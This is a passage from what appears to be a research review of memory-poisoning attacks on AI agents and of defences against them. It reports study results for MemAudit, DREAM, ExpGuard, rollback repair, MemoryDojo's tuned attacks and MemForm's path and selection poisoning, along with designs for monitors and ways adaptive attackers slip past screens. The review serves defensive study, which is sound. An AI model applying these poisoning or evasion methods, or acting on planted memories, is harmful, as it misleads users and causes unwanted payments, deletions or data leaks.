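The debate and persuasion figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary subjects, because Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused. Some of the changes may also have been improvements, since Claude often refused these requests and could persuade the other model that they were harmful.

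Asking an agent about its beliefs would miss some changes in its behaviour. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated beliefs but 40.0% of its actions. In longer tests of persuasion, stated beliefs moved in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing in later ones. Questions about beliefs might therefore give early warning, but a monitor should also include small test tasks that make the agent choose an action. The defender would need to know how often those choices vary by chance. GPT-5's actions changed about 10% of the time whether it had been reading or doing research, even though research barely affected its stated beliefs.

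Filtering out passages on a sensitive subject may not prevent this drift. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most similar to each survey topic and repeated the reading test on a smaller set of texts and questions. After reading the conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases without masking and in 83–90% of cases with up to 200 sentences masked. The researchers suggest that the framing of the whole text matters more than particular facts, though their similarity measure may have missed some relevant sentences.

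The researchers did not test a countermeasure or measure how long the changes lasted. Starting a new session should undo a change that exists only in the context window, because the model itself has not changed. But if the agent has saved a summary of the discussion, the shifted view may carry over to the new session.

An alarm also has to distinguish drift from learning, because an agent should change its answer when the user provides a new address or better evidence. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, includes a test of whether models revise beliefs because of evidence or conversational pressure. A monitor that records the source of each change could make a similar distinction by treating a correction from the user differently from a view that shifted during a long argument.

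### Watching actions, memories and activations

A monitor can instead record the user's request and each tool call the agent proposes, and have a second model judge whether the call serves the request. An unexplained transfer of a customer list would raise an alarm, but a rent payment to a false account number probably would not, because the user did ask the agent to pay the rent. Like a permission system, the monitor should read the user's original messages. To catch gradual change, it also has to check a whole series of actions, because each one may be only slightly further from the request than the last.

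A second model can also audit the memories that the agent retrieves, recording a verdict on each entry and raising an alarm if the text looks manipulative, risky or inconsistent. Chen, Pan and colleagues (*ExpGuard*, 2026) tested this on lessons that agents had saved from earlier tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored each lesson for risk after being shown a few examples. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 41–49% of the risky lessons, whereas random selection would catch 10%. An auditor that reads entries one at a time will also miss a change spread over many small edits, unless it can compare the current memory with older versions.

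Another possible monitor reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A defender would record activations while the model relied on true and on planted beliefs, train a small classifier to separate the two, and raise an alarm when the classifier's score passed a threshold. A slow change might show up as a trend in the scores long before any of them passed the threshold. This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that use a model through an online service usually lack. It may also fail on plain falsehoods, since there is no evident reason why a model would process "15 playlists" in its memory differently from "20 playlists".

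### Finding the entry behind a failure

Once a failure has come to light, an investigator can test which memory caused it. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, do this by removing one retrieved memory at a time and running the request again. The influence of memory m is the resulting drop in harm:

influence(m) = h(y) − h(y₋ₘ)

Here y is the original output, y₋ₘ is the output without the memory, and h scores how harmful an output is. MemAudit also gives each memory an anomaly score, which is high if the memory contradicts others on similar subjects. It combines the two scores, weighting influence at 0.6 and anomaly at 0.4, and removes the highest-ranked memories.

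The influence score can fail when several false entries support one another. In the playlist experiment, the agent retrieved three entries with the same false count. If removing any one of them leaves the answer at 15, all three have an influence of zero. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which the anomaly score is meant to offset. They also report that the method has a clear limit when poisoning is dense. The method also requires a person or system to recognise that the original output was harmful.

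MemAudit reduced the success of the query-only attack MINJA in tests where poisoned entries made up 15–20% of the memory. On a question-answering task, attack success fell from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o, from 50% to 0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 70% to 10% with a DeepSeek model. On a planning task, it fell from at least 80% to 0% with all three models. Deleting the same number of memories at random left attack success at 49–87%.

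The researchers measured these results on the same tasks they had used to find the bad entries, so the results don't show whether any remaining poison would have affected new questions. In a later study by another team, an adapted version of MemAudit did much worse, removing only 31% of the faulty memories.

### Undoing what the entry caused

Deleting the false entry may not be enough. If an agent has stored a false backup address, it may also have written a plan that uses the address and a note that last week's backup went there. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a rollback method that looks for these consequences. Like MemLineage, it relies on records that the framework made while the agent was working. It has five steps:

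1. Build a graph that links memories to the claims, plans, tool calls, answers and new memories that depended on them.
2. Start from the faulty entry and follow the links to everything it may have affected.
3. Keep any affected item that also has independent support, such as an unaffected tool result.
4. Delete the faulty entry, mark unsupported claims as invalid and quarantine derived memories that still contain the false details.
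5. Run again only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

The researchers built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. The faulty memories were poisoned, out of date, taken from another user or distorted by a summary. The researchers identified the faulty memories for every method. After each repair, they also loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request to see whether the failure returned. The fourth column of the table combines the two before it.

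| Method | Answer corrected | Failure returned, among corrected cases | Corrected and stayed correct | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Adapted MemAudit | 32.0% | 29.2% | 23% | 98.0% | 10.4 |
| LLM judge | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Rollback, with all steps run again | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

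Rollback corrected the most answers, but the LLM judge produced slightly more repairs that lasted. Rerunning every repeatable step gave the most durable results but took about four times as many model calls as ordinary rollback. Most of the returning failures involved out-of-date memories, where the problem came back in 78.1% of corrected cases.

The ranking changed in a harder test of 50 cases adapted from LongMemEval-V2, most of which contained two to four poisoned memories. Rollback corrected 68.0% of the answers and the LLM judge corrected 26.0%. Few of the failures returned after either repair. This test is closer to a deliberate attack, so the result favours rollback for repairing poisoned memory.

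Neither test provides much evidence about how well the method cleans up derived memories. In the 150 main cases, it found 143 memories that might derive from a faulty one, classified 141 as independently supported, and quarantined none. Its support rule is also lenient, because a memory needs only one unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of its content. A note that combines a real project name with a false backup address could therefore stay in memory.

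Rollback repairs only the agent's own records. It can't take back a customer list the agent has already sent, and the agent can safely repeat a payment or booking after a rollback only if the tool has a way to reverse the first one.

### Weakening suspicious memories

A framework can also reduce a memory's influence without deleting it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, present a method called DREAM that gives every memory a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its retrieval score by that weight. Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding and calculates a stability score:

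R = s + p + exp(2(s − 1))

Here, s is the similarity between the noisy embedding and the original. The term p is high if the noisy embedding is much closer to the original than to the average of all memories. DREAM treats a memory as suspicious if its R is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and lowers its weight over repeated rounds. Memories that have helped with successful tasks lose weight more slowly or regain it.

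Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on an agent that answers questions about two hospital databases, eICU and MIMIC-III, and on StrategyQA, which contains general-knowledge questions that require several reasoning steps. The LLM auditor reads the retrieved memories and removes suspicious content before the agent sees them. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by accuracy on ordinary questions for agents using GPT-5.4-mini.

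| Attack and task | No defence | LLM auditor | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100%, 70.8% | 100%, 79.7% | 65.2%, 73.9% | 2.1%, 85.0% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100%, 54.6% | 37.6%, 55.8% | 12.1%, 53.9% | 0%, 62.3% |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0%, 26.2% | 21.5%, 30.5% | 7.0%, 47.0% | 0%, 61.2% |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7%, 69.5% | 72.7%, 58.3% | 14.4%, 58.3% | 1.6%, 77.0% |
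| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4%, 44.2% | 65.3%, 49.7% | 0%, 42.4% | 0%, 49.1% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8%, 28.5% | 0%, 52.5% | 68.6%, 20.4% | 12.0%, 58.4% |

DREAM did best overall, though on StrategyQA the auditor stopped MINJA completely while DREAM let 12% through. DREAM's advantage also depended on the retrieval system. When Liu and colleagues repeated the AgentPoison test on StrategyQA with REALM, DREAM's accuracy was 36.5%, compared with about 47% for both the auditor and A-MemGuard. DREAM's 85.0% and 61.2% came from the settings that gave the highest accuracy when the researchers varied them on the same tasks, so the figures might be lower on new tasks.

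The formulas don't fully explain why DREAM works. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so for embeddings of the same length, the expected value of s is the same whatever the memory contains. The third term depends only on s, so it adds no new information. Only a memory's distance from the average, or differences in embedding length, can then distinguish poisoned entries. Yet on eICU, a version that used only s still cut AgentPoison's success rate to 3.7%. The record of which memories had been useful may therefore account for much of DREAM's effect.

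That record needs a reliable signal that a task succeeded. If a user accepts the wrong answer that they have 15 playlists, the agent may count the task as a success and strengthen the false memory. DREAM's rule could also weaken accurate memories that are rarely used because, read literally, it lowers the weight of a memory that passes the noise test but has not yet proved useful. With the hospital agent's settings, such a memory would fall below a tenth of its original weight after six rounds. Harmless memories kept nearly all their weight in Liu and colleagues' plots, so their starting values may prevent this, but a personal assistant may hold many important facts it hasn't needed yet.

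### Repairing lessons before the agent reuses them

ExpGuard deals with lessons an agent has drawn from earlier tasks. In one example, an agent has learned that routine cleanup means clearing the whole workspace. A user later asks it to delete only the temporary files, but because of that lesson it deletes the project files too.

To train ExpGuard, the researchers ran the same task twice from the same saved state, once with the original lesson and once with its instructions neutralised. They labelled the lesson an attack risk if only the original led to a successful attack, and a task risk if the agent completed the user's task only with the neutralised version. A neural network then learned to predict both risks from the lesson's text, its origin and the current task.

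ExpGuard checks each lesson when the agent retrieves it. If either predicted risk is too high, a language model rewrites the lesson and ExpGuard checks the new version. If either risk is still too high after a set number of rewrites, ExpGuard withholds the lesson.

The researchers tested ExpGuard against three kinds of attack on three benchmarks for agents that carry out long tasks. The table shows the results for an adapted version of sleeper memory poisoning. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of legitimate tasks completed. In this test, Claude Opus 5.5 was the auditor and could rewrite suspicious lessons.

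| Benchmark | No defence | LLM auditor | A-MemGuard | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STATE-Bench | 57.4%, 30.6% | 32.8%, 51.7% | 17.2%, 58.6% | 14.4%, 63.8% |
| AppWorld | 52.7%, 38.1% | 30.4%, 53.8% | 29.1%, 57.4% | 26.5%, 59.9% |
| MemoryArena | 71.6%, 18.5% | 39.2%, 45.1% | 20.3%, 54.9% | 17.5%, 61.2% |

ExpGuard had the lowest attack success and the highest task completion in all nine combinations of attack and benchmark. It still let through 8.8–26.5% of attacks, and its lead over A-MemGuard against the sleeper attack was less than three percentage points. The main comparison doesn't include agents that had never been attacked, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance ExpGuard restored.

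ExpGuard's results depended heavily on its threshold. At a threshold of zero, it stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 11–13% of their tasks because they received no lessons. Averaged over the three attacks, the published results match the peaks in task completion that the researchers found by varying the threshold, so a threshold chosen before the test might do somewhat worse.

At a false positive rate of 10%, ExpGuard found 69–76% of the risky lessons, far more than Claude Opus 5.5. But about two in three of its alarms would have been for harmless lessons in one setting, where about 6.6% of the lessons were risky and ExpGuard caught 70.8% of them. These false alarms do less damage than they would in a screen that deletes entries, because ExpGuard tries to rewrite a lesson before withholding it.

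ExpGuard's protection also begins only when the agent explicitly retrieves a lesson, so the memories that systems such as HERMES and Letta load automatically would need a separate check. Plain falsehoods, such as a false playlist count, may be harder for it to learn to handle, because its training method neutralises instructions and these contain none.

### Asking the agent or the user to clean up

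The simplest repair is to ask the agent to clean its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model. In one example, a supplier's document gives payment details valid only until the end of June. The agent stores the details without the date, and in July it pays the old account.

False content stayed in memory in 84.2% of all cases. The researchers then gave every agent the same neutral request to repair its memory, without identifying the false entry. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agent removed or corrected the false content and kept all the harmless memories it was supposed to keep. The choice of memory system changed this rate by up to 41.3 percentage points compared with the agent's built-in memory. A language model judged the outcomes and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of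 the time, so small differences between systems may not be reliable.

A user reviewing a memory list may notice a new backup address they never approved. They are less likely to spot a wrong detail in a long summary, or a true entry that has lost its expiry date. The list would be easier to check if it showed when each entry was added, where it came from and which answers it has affected. When a user deletes an entry, the system should also search for notes derived from it, since the same false address may appear under another heading.

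If the user knows roughly when the trouble began, the framework could restore a copy of the memory from before that date. This removes any notes derived from the planted entry without having to trace them, but it also removes every true memory saved since. A framework with reliable records of where each entry came from could then add back later entries that came directly from the user and leave the agent's own summaries for review.

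## Tests against attackers who adapt

Many of the best results for memory defences, including those for TMA-NM and the identity gate, come from tests in which attackers don't revise their attacks when the defence stops them. A real attacker who fails can change the text and try again, so how much each result shows about real attacks depends on the kind of attacker tested.

### Four levels of test

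Tests of a defence fall roughly into four levels:

- In a fixed test, researchers use an attack that somebody designed without the defence in mind.
- In a disguised test, they reword or repackage a fixed attack, for example by passing it through the agent's own summary.
- In an informed test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs an attack to get past it, but doesn't learn from failed attempts.
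- In an iterative test, the attacker tries an attack, sees how the defence responds, revises the attack and tries again.

A defence that fails a fixed test will also fail the harder ones, because an attacker who can adapt can still use the fixed attack. Passing a fixed test is much weaker evidence of how a defence will do on harder tests. Three memory defences have already done worse on harder tests: laundered attacks for the content-scoring rule in Louck's comparison, synonym replacement for MEMSAD, and reworded forgeries for SENTINEL.

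### Why a low success rate can mislead

Suppose a screen stops 95 of the 100 attacks in a published collection, so the attack success rate is 5%. An attacker sends the agent 50 different versions of a false memory. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

If a screen misses 5% of attacks, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, even without learning anything between attempts. One success may be enough for an attack on memory, because the entry stays in the store.

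Real attempts aren't independent, and why the screen let only 5% of the attacks through matters more than the number. Suppose it looks for 20 suspicious phrases, and 95 of the 100 attacks happen to contain one. The 5% then reflects which attacks were collected, and an attacker who works out the list can leave the phrases out and succeed every time. But if the screen stopped those 95 attacks because they came from an untrusted channel, rewording them 50 times would achieve nothing, even though a fixed test would give the same 5%.

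The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on the setting. Fifty rejected entries from one sender should raise an alarm if the framework logs them, but an attacker who practises on a private copy of the same memory system leaves no record in those logs.

### From jailbreaks to memory

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

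Memory screens should also be tested against attackers who adapt. They use many of the same components as those defences, such as trained classifiers and language models acting as judges, and there is no obvious reason why rewording would fool these components less often when the text is being saved to memory.

The success rates don't apply to attacks on memory, because the attacker has less feedback. Someone who plants a web page usually can't see whether the agent stored its content, and the effect may come weeks later. The study is also weak evidence about defences that judge content by its origin, since rewording a page doesn't change the channel that the framework recorded.

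Against plain falsehoods, an attacker may not need to adapt at all, since Aegis's screen let through every one of Karunanidhi's untuned false entries.

### Tuning an attack to the memory system

*MemoryDojo* measures how much an attacker gains by practising. It compares five open-source memory systems without any added defence, so its results show what a defence would have to handle but do not measure how well any defence works.

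The benchmark has 155 series of 3 to 60 tasks, each set in an office, banking, travel or Slack environment. The agent starts each task with a fresh context window but keeps one memory store for the whole series. The attacker acts only once, adding text to one tool result, normally in the first task. The text is meant to make the agent repeat an unwanted action in later tasks, such as sending a fixed email, transferring $10 or recommending a particular hotel.

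The researchers first used untuned text. They then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, revise the text for each memory system over several rounds. The model received a description of how the system stores and retrieves entries, and reports on whether earlier versions had reached memory, been retrieved in a later task and changed the agent's behaviour. They did this tuning in a separate practice environment with different tasks and tools.

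The table shows results for series in a single environment, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Each cell gives the figure for the untuned attack, followed by the figure for the tuned attack.

| Memory system | Attack text reached memory | Later tasks where it was retrieved | Later tasks where the attack succeeded | Series with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9%, 97.9% | 89.8%, 93.4% | 21.0%, 44.0% | 45.7%, 71.0% |
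| Graphiti | 98.4%, 100% | 33.4%, 30.6% | 7.8%, 9.3% | 24.7%, 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9%, 95.7% | 64.9%, 72.2% | 15.3%, 46.3% | 16.7%, 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8%, 77.4% | 56.7%, 71.7% | 7.9%, 21.0% | 14.5%, 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9%, 98.9% | 86.2%, 92.8% | 20.4%, 29.8% | 38.7%, 66.7% |

Tuning the attack changed the systems' ranking as well as the attack's success rates. Against the untuned attack, Letta looked safer than A-MEM and Memora, and Mem0 looked about as safe as Graphiti. The tuned attack's success rate per task was highest against Letta, and more than twice as high against Mem0 as against Graphiti. Someone choosing a memory system from the untuned results could easily have picked one that was more vulnerable to the tuned attack.

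Tuning the attack text helped at different stages in Mem0 and Letta. With Mem0, more of the text survived the step that extracts facts from a session. With Letta, the text was retrieved only slightly more often, but when it was, the agent followed it 64% of the time instead of 24%. Tuning barely helped against Graphiti, which keeps the full record of a session but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking series that the researchers inspected, the record contained the attacker's text word for word, but the returned facts left it out. Graphiti's design looks like an obstacle to the attack, though the tuning ran for a fixed number of rounds and a longer search might find a way around it.

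On three of the five systems, the tuned attack also succeeded less often in the task where the agent first read the text. With Graphiti, its success rate in that task was 4.3%, compared with 23.1% for the untuned attack. A monitor that watched only that task would have had fewer successful attacks to detect, even though more later tasks went wrong.

The researchers reused the same tuned text on three other models. Attacks through A-MEM and Memora still succeeded in 24–49% of later tasks. The success rate through Letta ranged from 4.9% with GPT-5.4 mini to 35.3% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Since nobody tuned the text for these models, the low figure for GPT-5.4 mini is close to a result from a test with a fixed attack.

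The same caution applies to the most encouraging result in *MemoryDojo*. When the memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, the attack succeeded in only 1.5–5.3% of later tasks on four systems and never on Letta. Letta's rate was 14.3% with the same mix of environments but without that history. The older memories compete with the attacker's text for retrieval, and they may also affect what Letta promotes to the part of memory it always shows the model. But the attack was tuned only in practice runs that started with an empty memory. A low rate per task can also still affect many users over time. On Memora, the attack succeeded in 5.3% of tasks, but 45% of task series had at least one successful attack.

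### Corrupting what an agent learns

*MemForm* does test defences, against attacks on the process by which an agent turns experience into a general rule. In one of its scenarios, a customer-support agent decides whether to merge two tickets that may be duplicates. It should do so only when the account and order details match. The benchmark tries to teach it to merge other tickets too, in five ways:

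- Content poisoning writes the wrong rule directly into memory.
- Evidence poisoning replaces three of the four records the agent learns from with forged ones, in which merging unmatched tickets turned out well.
- Scope poisoning uses only genuine records, arranged so that an action that worked in particular circumstances appears to work more generally.
- Selection poisoning starts from a pool of nine genuine records and changes which four the agent keeps.
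- Path poisoning keeps the same six genuine records but changes their order, so that those favouring the wrong action come last.

Content poisoning assumes that the attacker can write to the agent's memory store. Selection and path poisoning assume some influence over what the agent experiences, what it keeps or the order in which it learns. To show that neither requires access to the memory system, the researchers simulated an attacker who controls only when outside events finish. This attacker could produce all of the benchmark's poisoned selections and orders, but only with complete control over the timing and no interference from other events.

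The researchers built 1,016 cases and used the same model to form the memory and make the later decision. The memory was a written rule of at most 120 words, and the agent couldn't see the original records when it decided. An attack could count as a success only on questions the agent answered correctly both with no memory and with a clean memory. The table gives success rates on multiple-choice questions.

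| Model | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 71.8% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.0% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 44.7% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 19.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.6% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% |

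Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the wrong rule and the forged records fairly well but was much more vulnerable to a misleading selection of genuine records. Average success rates were higher for all six models when they answered in their own words, although the two answer formats covered different questions. Results were similar on LangChain and LlamaIndex, two agent frameworks that ran the same kind of memory.

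These rates describe what happens once an attacker has the assumed influence. They don't show how hard it would be to get.

### Five defences against the same attacks

The researchers then added five defences to agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. One was a keyword filter that looked for commands, and another used a language model to judge whether each record was fit to store. A memory sanitiser, for which *MemForm* cites Sunil and colleagues, removed or rewrote suspicious sentences. Task Shield, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, checks whether instructions and responses contribute to the user's task.

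The fifth was an adaptation of A-MemGuard. A-MemGuard normally compares retrieved memories while an agent plans an action, but this benchmark has no equivalent steps. The adapted version compared the records from which the agent had formed its rule, set aside those whose reasoning disagreed with the rest, and gave the agent lessons based on them. The researchers also had to adapt Task Shield because their agents didn't use tools.

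Each cell gives the attack success rate on DeepSeek V4 Flash, then on Claude Sonnet 5.

| Defence | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7%, 20.4% | 66.2%, 19.1% | 70.4%, 46.9% | 68.9%, 52.4% | 56.8%, 37.1% |
| Keyword filter | 31.7%, 20.4% | 66.2%, 19.1% | 70.4%, 46.9% | 68.9%, 52.4% | 56.8%, 37.1% |
| Memory sanitiser | 31.7%, 20.4% | 66.2%, 19.1% | 70.4%, 46.9% | 68.9%, 52.4% | 55.2%, 36.1% |
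| LLM judge | 30.7%, 18.7% | 65.3%, 20.4% | 69.5%, 48.7% | 68.2%, 54.5% | 53.6%, 19.2% |
| Task Shield, adapted | 30.3%, 18.3% | 60.7%, 17.3% | 63.8%, 44.0% | 63.6%, 46.2% | 53.0%, 36.1% |
| A-MemGuard, adapted | 31.7%, 20.4% | 63.9%, 30.7% | 66.1%, 46.3% | 69.9%, 55.4% | 21.4%, 14.2% |

The defences did badly in this fixed test, even though nobody had tuned these attacks to any of them and the researchers did not pick cases by whether the attack worked. An attacker who adapted could do at least as well.

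The keyword filter blocked nothing on DeepSeek because the records contain no commands of the kind it looks for. The sanitiser examines records one at a time, and in path poisoning the clean and poisoned histories contain the same records in different orders. The LLM judge still flagged 14.0% of the records in the poisoned orders and 4.1% in the clean ones, so its verdicts presumably depended on how the records were ordered or grouped.

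The adapted A-MemGuard greatly reduced path poisoning but did little against other attacks, and on Claude Sonnet 5 it raised the success rate of evidence poisoning from 19.1% to 30.7%. On DeepSeek, it set aside more records from clean histories than from poisoned ones (46.5% versus 17.9% for scope poisoning). Poisoned histories could be more consistent than genuine experience, which is varied. In evidence poisoning, three of the four records were forged, so most of the entries available to the consensus check were false, as with FARMA. In content poisoning, there was only one entry, so the check did not run.

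The adaptation may have performed worse than the original because it had to approximate how A-MemGuard finds relevant lessons and, like all the LLM-based defences in this comparison, used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. The defences also had no independent record of which events had really happened, so the results provide little evidence about systems that track provenance, such as TMA-NM or MemLineage. Origin labels might expose forged records but wouldn't directly help with selection or path poisoning, in which every record is genuine.

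### Changing how memory forms

Changing the memory system itself worked better against some of these attacks than any of the added defences. In the main path-poisoning tests, the agent revised its rule after each new record, which gave the last few records a lot of influence. When the agent instead read the whole ordered list at once, path poisoning succeeded 0% of the time on DeepSeek and 1.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. On the same questions, the success rates were 53.7% and 33.5% when the agent revised the rule record by record, and 99.3% and 58.0% when it used a method that favoured recent records.

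Keeping more records also helped. In the selection tests, an agent that formed its rule from all nine records, instead of the four that the attacker favoured, answered correctly 96.2% of the time on DeepSeek (up from 28.8%) and 93.7% on Claude Sonnet 5 (up from 47.6%). Using all nine records removes the attacker's choice but also gives the agent more evidence, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

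An attacker who knew about either change could switch to forging records. The researchers tested this with a memory that stores every record separately and retrieves the two most relevant, without forming a rule. The order of the records made no difference in any of 209 cases, but evidence poisoning still succeeded on 110 of 219 questions.

A defense could also check both the finished rule and the records behind it. On DeepSeek, the four attacks that work through experience succeeded 84–92% of the time when the resulting memory recommended the wrong action, and 3–37% of the time when it did not. A reviewer who knew the correct policy could check a short written rule for a wrong recommendation, but for a personal assistant, often only the user would know what the rule should be.

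### Who has tested what

The next table lists the main defences and the attacker used in each test. In every row but the first, the defence's own designers ran the test. The last column lists tests by other teams, and a dash means that no other study discussed so far repeated the test.

| Defence | Tested by | Attacker | Models | Result | Tests by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected identity fields | Nobody | Not tested | – | – | – |
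| Identity gate | Wang and colleagues | Fixed | GPT-4o-mini | No significant bias remained | – |
| Aegis | Karunanidhi | Fixed | Claude Sonnet 5 | Screening refused none of 360 falsehoods, and ranking raised utility retained from 35% to 56% | – |
| Trust score | Sunil and colleagues | Fixed | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Stored nothing with one model and 54 poisoned entries with the other | A related sanitiser had almost no effect in *MemForm* |
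| MEMSAD | Gowda | Informed | Embedding model | 80–100% of poisoned entries avoided detection | – |
| MemLineage | Ouyang and Hou | Informed | Mostly scripted, without a live model | Three attacks worked at default settings, none at stricter ones | – |
| Provenance firewall | Xu and colleagues | Fixed | Six small open models | No attack succeeded while the labels were intact | – |
| TMA-NM | Louck | Informed, scripted | Eight, including Claude Opus 4.1 | No attack succeeded in the main comparison | – |
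| A-MemGuard | Wei and colleagues | Fixed | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 8B | AgentPoison's success fell by 11–94% | FARMA succeeded 38–100% of the time, and *MemForm* tested an adaptation |
| SENTINEL | *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* | Fixed | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 70B | 0–6% of attacks succeeded | No protection against an informed attacker in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* |
| Nous with provenance cap | Singh | Disguised | Simulation | Laundered reports always succeeded | – |
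| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | Fixed | GPT-4o | No hijacking attack succeeded | – |
| MemAudit | Tan and colleagues | Fixed | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek | 0–10% of attacks succeeded after repair | An adapted version removed 31% of faulty memories |
| DREAM | Liu and colleagues | Fixed | GPT-5.4-mini | 0–12% of attacks succeeded | – |

The strongest attackers in the table knew the defence but did not keep revising their attacks against it. The automated attacker that reworded its forgeries to defeat SENTINEL came closest to doing so. *MemoryDojo* shows that this kind of iterative search is practical, but it tested the search on memory systems with no defence.

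Other teams have tested A-MemGuard more than any other defence here. Several, including Liu and colleagues with DREAM, used it as a baseline for their own defence, which gave them a reason to accept a weak result for A-MemGuard. *MemForm* proposes no rival defence, but it tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard, so the original's performance remains uncertain. Disagreements between these tests are hard to interpret because the attacks, models and versions of A-MemGuard all differ.

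### Where an iterative attacker would start

Most of an iterative test for the identity gate already exists. Repeating the search that Wang and colleagues used to tune their sentences, but with the gate on, would show whether it finds sentences that pass the check and still change the agent's behaviour. The test should measure the agent's allocations as well as its stated belief, because the gate's note could affect the allocations too.

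Karunanidhi built a tool for testing Aegis's screening against adaptive attacks but didn't complete the planned series of tests before publication, and calls that series "the single most valuable missing measurement". Karunanidhi therefore doesn't claim that the screening withstands an attacker who adapts, and expects such an attacker to avoid the wording that the rules detect and to write entries that match users' questions even more closely.

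Wording an untrusted entry to match the question more closely would have limited success against Aegis's revised ranking. A user's entry has an advantage equivalent to 0.544 in similarity, and similarity can't exceed 1. If the other terms are equal, no untrusted entry can outrank a user's entry whose similarity to the question is above about 0.46. An attacker would do better to get a false entry stored under a trusted label, which Karunanidhi assumes is impossible but Louck's laundering attacks are designed to achieve. Under the strict ranking, an attacker who can route true information through an untrusted channel can also make the agent stop finding it, without planting anything false.

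An iterative test of TMA-NM should focus on the step that traces a value in an action to the memory that supplied it. The attacker could see each refusal and change how the false address appears in memory, up to a fixed number of attempts. Reporting the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would show how quickly the protection weakens, which a single rate from a fixed script can't show.

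## What the defences cost in ordinary use

Most of what an agent stores is harmless, and tests that count only blocked attacks don't show how a defence treats it. A screen that rejected every entry would score perfectly on such a test. Sunil and colleagues' trust-score screen did reject every entry in one run, leaving the agent with an empty memory.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose an agent writes 10,000 entries to its memory, and 10 of them are poisoned. A screen that catches 80% of poisoned entries and has a false positive rate of 3% would block 8 of the poisoned entries and miss 2. It would also block about 300 of the 9,990 harmless entries, or about 37 for each poisoned entry it blocks.

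The general formula is

harmless blocked / poisoned blocked = f(1 − p) / (d · p)

where p is the share of entries that are poisoned, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. For this screen to block no more harmless entries than poisoned ones, f would have to be about 0.08% or less. Showing that a screen is this accurate takes a large test. Even with no false positives at all, researchers would need about 3,700 harmless entries to be 95% confident of it, and many of the tests described so far used a few hundred.

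Karunanidhi found that Aegis refused about 0.09% of ordinary chat exchanges, which is close to this rate. But Aegis also let every plain falsehood through.

Counting entries treats them all as equally important. The screen in the example is worth having if a poisoned entry does, on average, more than about 37 times as much harm as a lost one. A false payment address could easily do that much harm, but a wrong playlist count probably wouldn't. The answer also depends on p, the share of entries that are poisoned, which none of the studies discussed here measured in real agents' memories.

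Defences can make ordinary use worse in four ways. They can lose memories, cause wrong or missing answers, add delay and tokens for checks, and require users to confirm things. A lost memory doesn't always lead to a bad answer, because the agent may never need it or may have the same fact in another entry. A designer can also reduce one of these problems by accepting more of another. If the screen in the example asked the user about each flagged entry instead of deleting it, the user would keep the 300 harmless memories but have to answer 308 questions.

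### Four defences on harmless conversations

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured three of these costs with no attack present, using 255 questions about five long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, each cut to 150 turns. Bhowmik ran every condition three times and changed only the defence, keeping the same language model, memory system and grading method.

Three of the defences act before storage. Sanitisation looks for suspicious text patterns, a provenance check examines an entry's source, and an anomaly detector uses a language model to assess new content. The fourth, a reranker, uses a language model to assess the memories retrieved for each question and withholds those it classifies as untrustworthy. Since nobody had poisoned the conversations, every entry that a defence blocked or withheld was a false positive.

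| Defence | Harmless content blocked or withheld | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | None | No detectable loss | 0% |
| Provenance check | None | No detectable loss | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
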